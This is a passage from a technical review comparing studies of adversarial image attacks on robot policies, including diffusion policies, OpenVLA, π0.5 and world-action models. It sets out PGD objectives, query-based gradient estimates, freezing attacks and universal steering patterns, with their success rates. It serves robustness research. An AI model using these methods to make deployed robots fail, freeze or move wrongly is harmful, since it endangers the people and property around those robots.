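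The 80% does not match the paper's pseudocode. The step number k counts down from 100 to 1, and the attack runs whenever k is below 80, which is the 79 steps from k = 79 to k = 1. According to a comment beside that line, however, the attack covers only the last 20 steps.

| Reading | Denoising steps attacked | Gradient computations, at 40 per step | Saving against all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
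| Printed condition | 79 | 3,160 | 21% |
| Comment and text | 20 | 800 | 80% |

The saving is 80% only if the comment is right and the condition is a misprint. The pseudocode alone doesn't show which version produced the results.

The comparison with DP-Attacker is doubtful on either reading. Patil and colleagues say that DP-Attacker attacks the entire denoising process and requires a great deal of computation. That description fits the direct attack that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, but DP-Attacker itself computes 50 gradients, each through one denoising step. If Patil and colleagues ran 40 PGD rounds at each attacked step, as their pseudocode and settings indicate, their method computes at least 16 times as many gradients.

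The paper also does not compare early with late denoising steps, so the claim that late steps are the most vulnerable rests on the argument about randomness. One result suggests that the online attack missed stronger perturbations. On Lift, the diffusion policy had a 25% success rate under the online attack but 0% under the universal perturbation, which an online attacker could have reused.

### The evidence for early steps

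Tae and Lee did make the comparison, on models that use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network predicts a velocity, the direction from the current noisy chunk towards the finished one. The policy starts from random noise and takes ten steps, each time predicting a new velocity and moving a tenth of the way along it. It adds no more noise after the start.

The attacker in this study pastes a fixed square over about 2% of the wrist-camera image and may give its pixels any value. Each patch was optimised to change the velocity at one chosen denoising step as much as possible. In tests of π0 on four groups of simulated tasks, patches optimised for any of the first six steps made the model fail almost all the tasks it could otherwise complete, while those for the last four had almost no effect.

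Optimising the patch over several denoising steps made the attack weaker than optimising it for the first step alone. The first-step patch broke 99.8% of solvable tasks on average, compared with 77.5% for a patch optimised over the first three steps and 79.7% for the first five. Tae and Lee's explanation is that different steps require conflicting changes to the patch. The gradients for the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of about −0.35, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), so adding them cancelled part of each.

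They tested this explanation with PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting parts of gradients before adding them. PCGrad raised the share of broken tasks from 77% to 100% for the first five steps, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% for all ten. Conflicting gradients therefore seem to explain the loss over the first five steps, but only part of it over all ten.

In another experiment, Tae and Lee gave the model the patched image at a single denoising step and the clean image at all the others. When the patched image came early, the deviation in velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold, even though the later steps used clean images. An early error can therefore affect the rest of the calculation without further interference from the attacker.

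### Do the models and attacks explain the disagreement?

How much the two papers disagree depends on which reading of Patil and colleagues' pseudocode is right. If it selects the last 20 of 100 denoising steps, these correspond roughly to the last two of Tae and Lee's ten, where patches almost never worked. If the condition is correct as printed, it leaves out only the 21 noisiest steps and covers much of the range in which Tae and Lee's patches succeeded, so there is little conflict. The steps correspond only approximately because the two kinds of model remove noise at different rates.

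The models differ in how they denoise. Patil and colleagues' policy takes ten times as many steps and adds fresh noise along the way, which might give it more chances to correct an early error. *DIA* (2025), a study of attacks on image editing, found that attacks generally became weaker as the number of denoising steps rose from 20 to 50 to 1,000. Its explanation is that each small step has less influence on later ones, which leaves room to correct errors. But a robot policy under attack receives the perturbed image at every step, so the perturbation also affects the later steps that might correct an error.

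The attacks are also very different. Patil and colleagues computed new noise for each observation and spread it over the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 16 grey levels. Tae and Lee's patch had to work unchanged on hundreds of images. Conflicting gradients may be a greater problem for one small patch than for noise that can use every pixel. DP-Attacker mixes gradients from all stages of denoising and still reduced many policies' success rates to zero, whereas Tae and Lee's patch did poorly when it was optimised for all ten steps. DP-Attacker's targeted version may also avoid much of the conflict, because the gradients from every step push towards the same action.

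These differences could explain why the papers reach opposite conclusions, but neither paper varied them one at a time. Tae and Lee's controlled comparison is good evidence that early steps matter most for patches on the flow-matching model they tested. There is reason to expect something similar in diffusion policies, because the chunk is almost pure noise early on and the image supplies most of the information about what to do. Near the end, the chunk itself already contains most of that information. Which steps matter most for full-image noise on diffusion policies remains an open question. DP-Attacker already draws k at random, so a direct test would only require rerunning it on the released policies with k restricted to the early, middle or late steps.

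## How much must the attacker know about the policy?

DP-Attacker needs the policy's weights. An attacker without them has to rely on transfer from another policy. Patil and colleagues tested how often that works by training or downloading five kinds of policy and attacking each with noise computed on the others.

### Five policies under full knowledge

All five methods learn from human demonstrations:

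- Vanilla behaviour cloning (BC) trains a network to output the demonstrated action directly.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a spread of likely actions instead of one.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) gives each candidate action an "energy", low for actions a demonstrator would take, and picks the lowest.
- Diffusion policy is the denoising method that DP-Attacker targets, here in its convolutional version.
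- VQ-BET uses a transformer to choose from a learned catalogue of typical actions.

The tasks were Lift, Can, Square and PushT, with 50 random starting states and three random seeds. The budget was 16/256 for both the online and the universal attacks.

For BC, LSTM-GMM and VQ-BET, the attacker can raise the training loss, but IBC needs a different method. To disrupt IBC, the attacker raises the energy of the action the policy would choose on the clean image, so that it chooses a different candidate. Steering IBC towards a target action is harder, because the policy draws its candidates at random and will rarely draw the target. The attacker therefore adds the target action to a random set of candidates, lowers its energy relative to the rest, and repeats the process with fresh candidates.

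The table gives results for an attacker who has the target's own weights. The figures are success rates in per cent, or scores out of 100 for PushT.

| Policy | Lift: clean | Lift: online | Lift: universal | PushT: clean | PushT: online | PushT: universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 100 | 48 | 0 | 74 | 8 | 10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 9 |
| IBC | 95 | 21 | 64 | 68 | 38 | 14 |
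| Diffusion policy | 100 | 25 | 0 | 88 | 23 | 14 |
| VQ-BET | 100 | 8 | 0 | 72 | 10 | 8 |

These figures don't firmly support Patil and colleagues' ranking of VQ-BET as the most vulnerable method and diffusion policy as the most robust. LSTM-GMM did worst under the online attack on both tasks, and plain BC held up better than diffusion policy on Lift. Patil and colleagues suspect that VQ-BET's discrete choices make its output jump abruptly, and that randomness in choosing actions protects diffusion policy and IBC. IBC kept most of its success on Lift under the universal attack, but it could barely do Can or Square even with clean images.

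The ranking also depends on how well each attack suits each policy. On Lift, both BC and diffusion policy did better against fresh noise than against a fixed pattern, so BC's 48% under the online attack overstates its resistance.

Universal perturbations substantially reduced the performance of VQ-BET, LSTM-GMM and diffusion policy even with a budget of 4/256, or four grey levels. The paper plots these results but does not give numerical values.

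### Noise computed on another method

To test transfer, Patil and colleagues computed an untargeted universal perturbation on one policy and added it unchanged to another policy's images. The policies all used ResNet-18 image encoders (a standard 18-layer image network), but with separately trained weights.

Their baseline was random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the budget. Unless the software clips this noise, about a third of its values exceed the budget, and its overall strength matches that of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full budget. That makes it a fairer baseline than Chen and colleagues' clipped noise.

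Each cell below gives the target's result under random noise, then under noise computed on the target itself, then the range under noise from the other four methods.

| Target | Lift | PushT | Square | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 96 / 0 / 82–100 | 60 / 10 / 14–27 | 42 / 0 / 0–42 | 62 / 0 / 2–72 |
| LSTM-GMM | 84 / 0 / 0–50 | 61 / 9 / 8–14 | 36 / 0 / 0–10 | 94 / 0 / 24–98 |
| IBC | 80 / 64 / 72–84 | 64 / 14 / 24–47 | cannot do the task | cannot do the task |
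| Diffusion policy | 100 / 0 / 100 | 82 / 14 / 61–80 | 98 / 0 / 94–98 | 100 / 0 / 42–100 |
| VQ-BET | 98 / 0 / 94–98 | 55 / 8 / 17–31 | 64 / 0 / 32–62 | 96 / 4 / 68–92 |

On Lift, the attack's success depended almost entirely on knowing the target policy. Noise computed on the diffusion policy itself cut its success rate from 100% to zero, while noise computed on each of the other four policies left it at 100%. VQ-BET was almost as resistant to other policies' noise. Only LSTM-GMM was badly affected by it. Noise computed on BC reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to zero, but noise computed on LSTM-GMM left BC's at 94%.

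The results on PushT were very different. Every method except diffusion policy scored far lower under noise designed for any other method than under random noise, and for LSTM-GMM that noise was about as damaging as noise designed for LSTM-GMM itself. Lift's tolerance for error may explain the difference, since a perturbation that only partly transfers can cause failure on PushT but not on Lift.

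Diffusion policy resists noise made for other policies, except on the Can task, a result the paper's main text does not discuss. On Can, noise made for BC and for VQ-BET each cut its success to 42%, and noise made for LSTM-GMM cut it to 72%, while random noise had no effect. An owner could not safely assume that a diffusion policy is immune to attackers who lack its weights.

Noise computed on the diffusion policy also worked well against other policies. On Square, it cut the success rates of BC and LSTM-GMM to zero and that of VQ-BET to 32%, and no noise transferred from another method pushed any of the three lower. An attacker who had to guess the target's training method would have done well on Can and Square to compute the noise on a diffusion policy. IBC could hardly do Can, and its noise for that task was no more harmful than random noise. But a policy that performs poorly can still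 produce effective noise. On Square, which IBC also could not do, its noise cut LSTM-GMM to 10%, compared with 36% under random noise.

A gap of ten points in the table can easily be chance, because the figures for Lift, Square and Can appear to come from 50 runs each. All are multiples of 2%, as 50 runs would produce, although the stated design of 50 starts and three seeds implies 150.

Patil and colleagues infer that the methods learn partly similar features. Their test conditions favored transfer, because both policies had learned the same simulated task from the same camera views with the same encoder design.

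### A different task or a larger encoder

In another test, the attacker knew the training method but computed the noise on Lift and used it on a different task. On Can, the attack still worked against three of the four methods. It removed 50% of BC's usual success, 45% of diffusion policy's and 40% of LSTM-GMM's, but none of VQ-BET's. Random noise removed about 17%, 0%, 6% and 4% respectively, judging by success rates elsewhere in the paper.

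On Square, the same test gave weaker results. LSTM-GMM lost 39% of its usual success, VQ-BET 11% and diffusion policy 7%, while BC improved by 40%. Patil and colleagues suggest that the improvement is due to chance, or that a little noise can free a stuck robot. IBC's losses on both tasks mean little because its usual success rate was already close to zero.

They also computed noise on policies with a ResNet-18 encoder and applied it to policies trained with ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family. The paper gives no random-noise results for ResNet-50, so the nearest baseline is random noise on the ResNet-18 policies. Each cell shows the points the ResNet-50 policies lost to transferred noise, then the points the ResNet-18 policies lost to random noise.

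| Policy | Lift | PushT | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 25 / 4 | 42 / 12 | 36 / 13 |
| LSTM-GMM | 75 / 16 | 35 / 11 | 25 / 6 |
| IBC | 12 / 15 | 30 / 10 | cannot do the task |
| Diffusion policy | 0 / 0 | 24 / 6 | 57.5 / 0 |
| VQ-BET | 2 / 2 | 36 / 7 | 0 / 4 |

LSTM-GMM's loss on Can looks modest only because its ResNet-50 version succeeded in just 25% of clean runs; its success fell to zero under attack. The diffusion policy again resisted the attack completely on Lift but not on Can, where its success fell from 87.5% to 30%. Changing the encoder therefore protects some combinations of policy and task, but an owner would have to test each combination to find out which.

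Three results in these tables conflict with the earlier ones. When BC is attacked on Lift with noise computed on BC itself, its success rate is 0% in one table and 21% in another. In the same kind of test, IBC's rates are 64% and 85% on Lift, and 14% and 63% on PushT. The other repeated cases agree to within a point. Chance is a poor explanation, because a policy with a true success rate of 21% would almost never fail 50 times in a row. Patil and colleagues label the first set of attacks untargeted and leave the second unlabelled, so the two sets may come from different attacks. Until someone resolves this, the exact BC and IBC figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

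### Executing more actions per observation

An attacker who has the weights may still not know how the robot's software uses them. The diffusion policies in this study predicted 16 actions at a time and, by default, executed eight before taking new images. Patil and colleagues applied a universal perturbation on Lift and varied how many of the 16 predicted actions the policy executed. The policy became more robust as it executed more actions per observation.

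A policy that executes more actions per prediction receives fewer perturbed observations, which may give errors fewer chances to build up. In a run of 160 steps, a policy that executes one action per prediction makes 160 predictions from perturbed images, one that executes eight makes 20, and one that executes 16 makes ten.

That count can't fully explain the difference, because every action still comes from a perturbed image. Feedback between actions and images probably explains the rest. Each new observation combines the same noise with any drift from earlier errors, whereas the policy computes all the actions in a chunk from a single earlier view. The experiment did not separate these effects.

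Longer execution may also lower the robot's performance without an attack. The default of eight actions was not enough protection, since the universal perturbation still stopped the policy completely on Lift.

### Do published weights make white-box access realistic?

Patil and colleagues defend their white-box assumption by pointing out that developers increasingly publish the weights of robot policies. They are right about robots that run a published policy unchanged, because anyone can download the weights and compute gradients. They did this themselves with three of their five policies, but those were small and each was trained for one simulated task. They did not test large pretrained policies, for which the argument matters most.

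*TRAP* (2026), which attacks VLAs with patches, says practitioners commonly fine-tune a public checkpoint on private data because pretraining is expensive. The attacker then has the original weights but not the ones in the robot. Noise may transfer better between a public policy and its fine-tuned copy than between two policies trained separately, because the copy starts with the same features. How much of the noise's effect survives depends on how much fine-tuning changes those features.

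No published experiment appears to measure how much an attacker using full-image noise must know about the policy. The available tests use patches, and their results are mixed. In Wang, Li and Xu (2026), *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, patches optimised on one group of tasks almost completely disabled the openly released model OpenVLA on other groups, but two of three patch attacks transferred poorly on π0. In *TRAP*, attack success fell from 48% to 18% when the patch was moved from a fine-tuned model to its pretrained version. An attacker would usually need the opposite transfer, from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one.

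Fine-tuning may also leave parts of the policy unchanged. The attack in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) requires only the visual encoder and the layer that passes its features to the language model. The attacker perturbs the image so that these features differ as much as possible from those of the clean image. An attacker can still compute this perturbation exactly if the owner keeps the public encoder fixed and fine-tunes the rest, but has to rely on transfer if fine-tuning also alters the encoder.

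The attacker may not know the robot's instruction either. The adversarial images in *FreezeVLA* (2025) make a VLA stop moving and work across different instructions. More ambitious goals require more knowledge. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), the attacker aims to make the robot complete a different task from the one its user requested. This attacker has the policy's weights and gradients, and runs the policy in practice trials under the user's instruction before finalizing the perturbation.

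The argument that open weights give attackers the knowledge they need is therefore strong for unmodified public policies but unproven for private fine-tuned ones. Even with an unmodified public policy, the attacker needs access to the camera images.

### Queries instead of gradients

*When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on VLAs through images and text, treats white-box access as a way to measure the worst case and black-box access as the most realistic threat to deployed systems. Its black-box attacker can observe the policy's outputs, which makes it possible to estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the action changes.

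Doing this one pixel at a time takes a huge number of queries. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Pan and colleagues used the method on policies that play games and drive a simulated car. Each pixel needs two queries, one with its value slightly raised and one with it lowered, so an 84 by 84 greyscale image needs 14,112. Four colour images of that size, as in the cube-lifting example, would need 169,344.

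Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by testing random pixels first and then only the neighbours of those with large gradients. This method took about 1,200 to 6,100 queries per image and did similar damage in the driving simulator. They also used queries to train a copy of the target policy, then computed ordinary gradients on the copy. Both approaches did more damage to the driving policy than noise made with a separately trained policy, so querying the target helped the attacker more than having a similar substitute.

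Newer attacks use far fewer queries. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attacked world-action models, which predict future observations together with actions, using 17 queries for each new action chunk. They change every pixel at once in a random pattern u, then in the opposite pattern, and compare how far the action moves:

estimated gradient = u × [J(δ + c × u) − J(δ − c × u)] / 2c

J is the distance between the attacked action and the clean one, and c sets the size of the trial change. Each comparison takes two queries regardless of how many pixels the image has, but it measures the slope of J in only one random direction. Eight comparisons and one query on the clean image take 17 queries in total.

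The budget was about 8/255. Success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, were:

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Queries only | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and actions jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Predicts the future, then derives actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

Random noise caused most of the damage in the query-only column, accounting for 27 of the 37 points the joint model lost. Searching with queries added 9.5 points, and access to gradients would have added another 12.3. Some of the 9.5 points may also come from stronger noise, because the random values were spread evenly within the limits and so used only half the budget on average, while the search could push more pixels towards the limit.

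Li and colleagues report that noise computed on one variant of the model worked nearly as well against another variant as noise computed directly on that variant. The joint model succeeded in 64.1% of runs under transferred noise and 61.5% under direct noise. But random noise, which requires no knowledge of the model, reduced its success rate to 71.0%, so the transferred attack lowered it by about seven percentage points more.

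A query-only ("black-box") attacker also needs access beyond the queries themselves. In *BadWAM*, the attacker intercepts the current camera image, submits altered versions to the policy, and replaces the image that the robot uses. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) avoids queries by building a substitute policy from recordings of the task done safely, but its attacker must still read and alter every observation while the robot runs. Its perturbation limit applies to observation values in general, which need not be pixels. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses queries to design the surface of a textured ball, so the attacker can finish querying before placing the ball in the workspace.

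## Do the attacks work on vision-language-action and world-action models?

In simulation, noise of three to eight grey levels, computed with the model's weights, has made several vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world-action models (WAMs) fail almost every task. VLAs and WAMs are much larger than the single-task policies that Chen and colleagues and Patil and colleagues attacked. Their developers usually start from networks already trained on huge collections of images, text or video, then train them on robot demonstrations. The attacks succeeded even though such varied data might be expected to make a policy ignore faint noise.

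Most of the studies use LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated manipulation tasks in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have several stages, and even unattacked models fail them more often than tasks in the other suites.

### Pushing OpenVLA's features away from their clean values

OpenVLA has two pretrained image encoders. A projection layer converts their output into features that the language model can use. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, the encoder-only attack mentioned in the previous section, change the image so that these features point in a different direction:

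maximise 1 − cos(F(o + δ), F(o)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

F(o) is the vector of projected features for image o, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula contains no action, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong action results.

The team attacked four versions of OpenVLA, one trained for each LIBERO suite, and computed new noise for every image. They ran each task 50 times, for a total of 500 runs per suite. The table gives average success rates; with clean images, the average was 76.5%. The sparse attack changes only the tenth of the image where the encoder's attention is highest, usually around the robot's arm.

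| Budget | Random noise | Computed, full image | Computed, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.8 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| 4/255 | 74.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 8/255 | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |

These attacks used one gradient step per grey level in the budget, so four steps at 4/255. The paper's headline failure rate of 100% at 4/255 comes from six steps. The extra steps may have improved the noise, or they may have pushed it over the budget. The paper's equations clip each one-level step to the budget but not the running total, so six steps could move a pixel by six levels. If the code does the same, the 100% figure belongs to a larger budget, and the 9.3% success rate from four steps is the safer result for 4/255.

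Sparse noise, which targets only a tenth of the image, did as much damage as full-image noise, which suggests that noise on the other nine-tenths added almost nothing. The sparse version's lead of 0.7 points at 4/255 means little, because an attacker who may change the whole image can always choose the sparse pattern, and the best full-image noise therefore cannot be weaker. In the pseudocode, the attack starts from random noise over the whole image and restricts only the later updates, so the "sparse" version may still alter every pixel slightly. But random noise does OpenVLA so little harm that the chosen tenth must account for nearly all the damage in either case.

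A larger reported drop in OpenVLA's success rate is poor evidence about full-image noise. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, states that PGD noise of 16/255 cuts OpenVLA's LIBERO success from 95% to under 5%, and attributes the figure to a 2024 study by Taowen Wang and colleagues. But according to *When Alignment Fails*, both attacks in that study used patches.

### Attacking π0.5 through its action-generating steps

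*Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attacks π0.5, a VLA that generates actions by flow matching. In the paper's set-up, π0.5 generates each action chunk in five steps, so the finished chunk is the starting noise plus one-fifth of the sum of the five predicted velocities.

The attacker has all the weights and runs 40 PGD steps on each new observation. Pan and colleagues compared two objectives:

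endpoint only: maximise the average of ‖attacked action − clean action‖ over the next five actions

with path term: maximise the same average + w × the average of ‖attacked velocity − clean velocity‖ over the five steps

The robot executes five actions before it takes new images, so the first average covers only actions it will execute. The weight w lies between 0.24 and 0.60 and grows as the finished actions move further from their clean values. The two versions share a few smaller terms.

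To see how the objectives differ, suppose the action is a single number and some noise changes the five velocities by +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1. The changes cancel, so the finished action is the same as before and the endpoint objective is zero. The path term is 0.8, the average size of the changes. An attacker using the path term would keep this noise as a promising start, and might then adjust it until the changes no longer cancel. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that comparing velocities gives the attacker extra information, which matters most when the budget leaves little room to search, but they did not test this separately.

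The table shows how far each attack lowered the success rate, where 1.00 would be a fall from 100% to zero.

| LIBERO Spatial task | Budget | Endpoint only | With path term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Task 1 | 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Task 1 | 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Task 2 | 2/255 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Task 2 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Task 3 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Task 3 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

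The contrast between 0.38 and 0.17 comes from a single task. On the other two tasks, attacks with a budget of one grey level barely affected π0.5 under either objective. Pan and colleagues did not test LIBERO's other 37 tasks.

Each result covers the eight or nine random seeds left after the team excluded those on which the unattacked policy succeeded in fewer than 80% of runs. The paper reports three trials per seed, but its plotted results for individual seeds are all multiples of 0.2, which would be consistent with five trials. On task 1 at 1/255, the path term caused more failures on six of the eight seeds and the same number on the other two. This is reasonable evidence of an advantage on this task, though the paper's significance tests cover only how far the actions moved.

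The step size may also have been too large for either objective at the smallest budget, 1/255. Pan and colleagues kept it at 0.007 throughout, but 1/255 is only 0.0039, so a typical step would move a pixel nearly from one limit to the other. Smaller steps might have produced more effective noise.

The success of the path term seems to conflict with Tae and Lee's finding that a patch worked worse when they optimised it over all the denoising steps. Two differences between the attacks could explain this. Pan and colleagues computed new noise for each observation, whereas Tae and Lee used one fixed patch for hundreds of images. Pan and colleagues also kept the finished action in the objective.

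### Making the robot stop

*FreezeVLA* makes a robot do nothing, unlike the attacks so far, which make it do the wrong thing. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the user's instruction, and looks for noise within 4/255 that makes the model output a token meaning "stop" or "do nothing".

Noise computed for one instruction often fails on another, so the attacker computes it against many. The attacker first uses a language model to generate instructions that fit the scene. In each instruction, the attacker finds the word that most influences the stop token and replaces that word with a synonym that makes stopping less likely. The attacker then adjusts the image so that the model stops even under these harder instructions, and repeats the word replacement and image adjustment.

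The table gives the average share of tests in which the model froze, over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent.

| Model | Random noise | PGD, one instruction | PGD, many instructions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0 | 20.1 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| OpenVLA | 8.3 | 17.0 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 49.1 | 59.8 |

Most of the gain came from using many instructions. Replacing words with harder synonyms added only two or three points on SpatialVLA and OpenVLA, and about eleven on π0. The π0 result is harder to interpret because the paper describes π0 as a flow-matching model with continuous actions, yet has it stop with an end-of-sequence token. The experiment may have used a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

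These rates measure freezing rather than loss of task success, and a robot that freezes for one cycle might recover on the next image. *FreezeVLA* argues that freezing tends to last because a still robot's cameras don't move, so the same noise continues to fit the view. That is plausible in a still scene, but less so if people or objects move in front of the camera.

### World-action models attacked by queries

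*BadWAM*, a query-only attack by Li and colleagues, searches for noise that moves the action chunk as far as possible from the one produced without noise. The attacker does not need to know whether the task is succeeding, but this action-deviation objective assumes that a large enough change in the actions will cause failure. In the experiments, failed runs did accumulate larger action changes than successful ones. This could be partly because failed runs often continue until time runs out, giving the changes longer to add up.

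Success fell most for a variant that predicts the future during training but outputs only actions when it controls the robot. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, its LIBERO success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%, over 20 trials of each of the 40 tasks. The damage was uneven, and on 17 tasks the attacked model succeeded at most about a quarter of the time. Many failures built up gradually. In one run, the robot began sensibly, drifted, knocked over nearby objects and then failed to grasp the second item.

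Predicting the future while running did not consistently reduce the losses. On LIBERO, the two variants that do this lost 37 and 32 points, while the action-only variant lost 53. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, the action-only variant fell from 92.1% to 84.4% and the joint variant from 93.3% to 86.0%. The variant that predicts the future first and derives actions from it fell furthest, from 92.9% to 75.4%.

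Attacks on WAMs can leave the predicted future looking plausible while making the robot's action wrong. On LIBERO, Li and colleagues tested a version of *BadWAM* designed to do this, using several perturbation budgets. At a little over one grey level, the joint and future-first WAMs still completed the task in about 97% of runs. At about eight levels, they completed it in 63% and 67% of runs, respectively, and at about 25 levels, they completed it in none.

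### One fixed pattern that pushes the robot in a chosen direction

A query attacker has limited information, so *BadWAM* shows less than the worst case. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerTrace*, gave the attacker the weights and frames from the training data, and halved the budget to 4/255. The attacker prepares one pattern per model in advance and adds it to every frame from every camera, on every task of a benchmark suite:

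minimise the average of (α(o + δ) − α*)² over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every i

Here α is one component of the robot's action, such as the movement of its hand along one axis, and α* is the largest value of that component in the dataset. The average runs over recorded images with their instructions, the actions in each chunk, and the random noise the model starts from. The other components may take any value.

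Dai and colleagues computed the gradient through every denoising step, which Chen and colleagues had found slow and ineffective on a diffusion policy. The gradient may be more reliable on the WAMs because they add no new noise after denoising starts. An attacker who prepares the pattern beforehand also has time for slow calculations.

The pattern worked on all eight models. On LIBERO, it cut three models' success rates from averages of 96% or more to zero on every suite. The fourth model, LingBot-VA, still succeeded 2% to 11% of the time. On RoboTwin, the pattern cut seven models' success rates from 87–94% to at most 2%.

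Chaotic movement could also reduce success rates to near zero, so the team measured how far the executed action moved towards the target, as a percentage of half the action's range. The shift was 56–91% for the three weakest models on LIBERO, and 29–85% on RoboTwin. Random noise and *BadWAM*, with the same budget, shifted the action by less than 2%. LingBot-VA's action shifted by only about 20%, yet the model still failed nearly every task. A modest shift in the same direction at every step is apparently enough to cause failure, which fits the idea that targeted attacks do more damage because their errors do not cancel out.

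Dai and colleagues also found a possible reason why one pattern works on so many tasks. In six models, restoring 0.36% of the neurons in one group of layers to their clean values removed 72–96% of the push. In four of the eight models, the same small set of neurons carried most of the effect on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, so an attacker does not have to find a separate weakness for each task.

Li and colleagues' white-box attack, which optimised one perturbation on the first image of each run using 16 steps, left the joint model with 49.2% success at 8/255. Dai and colleagues' *SteerTrace* pattern cut the success of a joint model from the same family to zero with half that perturbation budget, so Li and colleagues' result was far from the worst case.

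### Has large-scale pretraining made the models robust?

Pretrained models often tolerate faint random noise but have still failed under computed noise. OpenVLA's success rate stayed at about 76% with random noise of eight grey levels and fell to zero with computed noise within the same limit. In Pan and colleagues' test at three grey levels, random noise had no effect on π0.5, while both PGD attacks made it fail in almost every run.

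The WAMs respond less consistently to random noise. On RoboTwin, noise of up to four grey levels changed most models' success rates by only a few percentage points, but on LIBERO's Long suite it cut FastWAM's success rate from 94% to 52%. Some large models are therefore sensitive even to noise that isn't optimized to attack them.

Ordinary noise far stronger than the faint perturbations above also harms OpenVLA. *When Alignment Fails* includes black-box attacks, part of a collection called VLA-Fool, that add standard kinds of camera noise without using the model. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, apparently in grey levels, led to failure in 48% of runs on average. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, led to failure in 85%.

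The paper gives no failure rate for clean images, so these figures overstate the damage that noise alone did. If its OpenVLA model resembled the versions Zhang and colleagues tested, Gaussian noise barely changed the failure rate on the Goal suite (19%, against 21% clean) but raised it from 12% to 87% on the Object suite. The average failure rate for speckle noise is also inconsistent, at 83.3% in the text and 53.8% in the table. The paper describes five trials per task, or 50 per suite, but a rate such as 21.43% cannot come from 50 runs.

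Developers do test policies under ordinary noise. The extended benchmark LIBERO-Plus adds sensor noise and changes the camera position, lighting, background, layout, robot state and instruction. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a new training method helped one policy most under altered camera positions and sensor noise. That gain is useful for a robot with a cheap camera, but it is little evidence that the policy would resist an attack, because PGD searches for the policy's weaknesses and sensor noise is unrelated to them.

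No one has proved that capable models must be fragile. Tai proves an upper limit on the sum of a policy's capability and its robustness. Capability is the information that the policy's action carries about an expert's action, and robustness is, roughly, the information that the attacked action still carries about the clean one. OpenVLA's action has seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so it can carry at most 7 × ln 256 = 38.8 nats (units of information), and the sum can be at most 77.6 nats. Tai's tighter estimates of the limit for OpenVLA at 8/255 are higher, at 86 to 142 nats. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore permits a policy that is both fully capable and fully robust.

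None of these studies isolates the effect of pretraining, which would require training the same architecture with and without it and attacking both in the same way. They also don't show that large models are more fragile than small ones. Some of Chen and colleagues' small policies withstood a universal perturbation with twice *SteerTrace*'s budget, but those policies did easier tasks and faced a different attack.

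### How far the results can be compared

The table collects the main results, with averages over suites where a study used several. All come from simulation.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Budget | Attacker's access | Trials | Clean success | Attacked success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 4/255 | Encoder and projection weights | 500 per suite | 76.5% | 9.3% |
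| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 8/255 | Encoder and projection weights | 500 per suite | 76.5% | 0% |
| Pan and colleagues | π0.5, one LIBERO task | 1/255 | All weights | 8 seeds, 3 trials each as stated | About 100% | About 62% |
| *FreezeVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 4/255 | All weights, not the instruction | Not comparable | Measures freezing | Froze in 95.4% of tests |
| *When Alignment Fails* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 30 | None needed to make the noise | 5 per task as stated | Not given | 51.5% |
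| Li and colleagues | Action-only FastWAM, LIBERO | About 8/255 | Queries | 20 per task | 96.5% | 43.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | FastWAM, LIBERO | 4/255 | All weights and training frames | 40 tasks | 96.5% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues | Seven WAMs, RoboTwin | 4/255 | All weights and training frames | 50 tasks | 87–94% | 0–2% |

The two FastWAM rows for LIBERO are the most comparable, because they appear to involve the same released model and have the same average success rate without an attack. The attacker with access to the model's weights did more damage than the one limited to queries, with half the perturbation budget. When Dai and colleagues ran *BadWAM* on this model at 4/255, the average success rate was about 82%, slightly higher than the 79% under random noise. The large drop that Li and colleagues measured at 8/255 therefore depends heavily on the budget.

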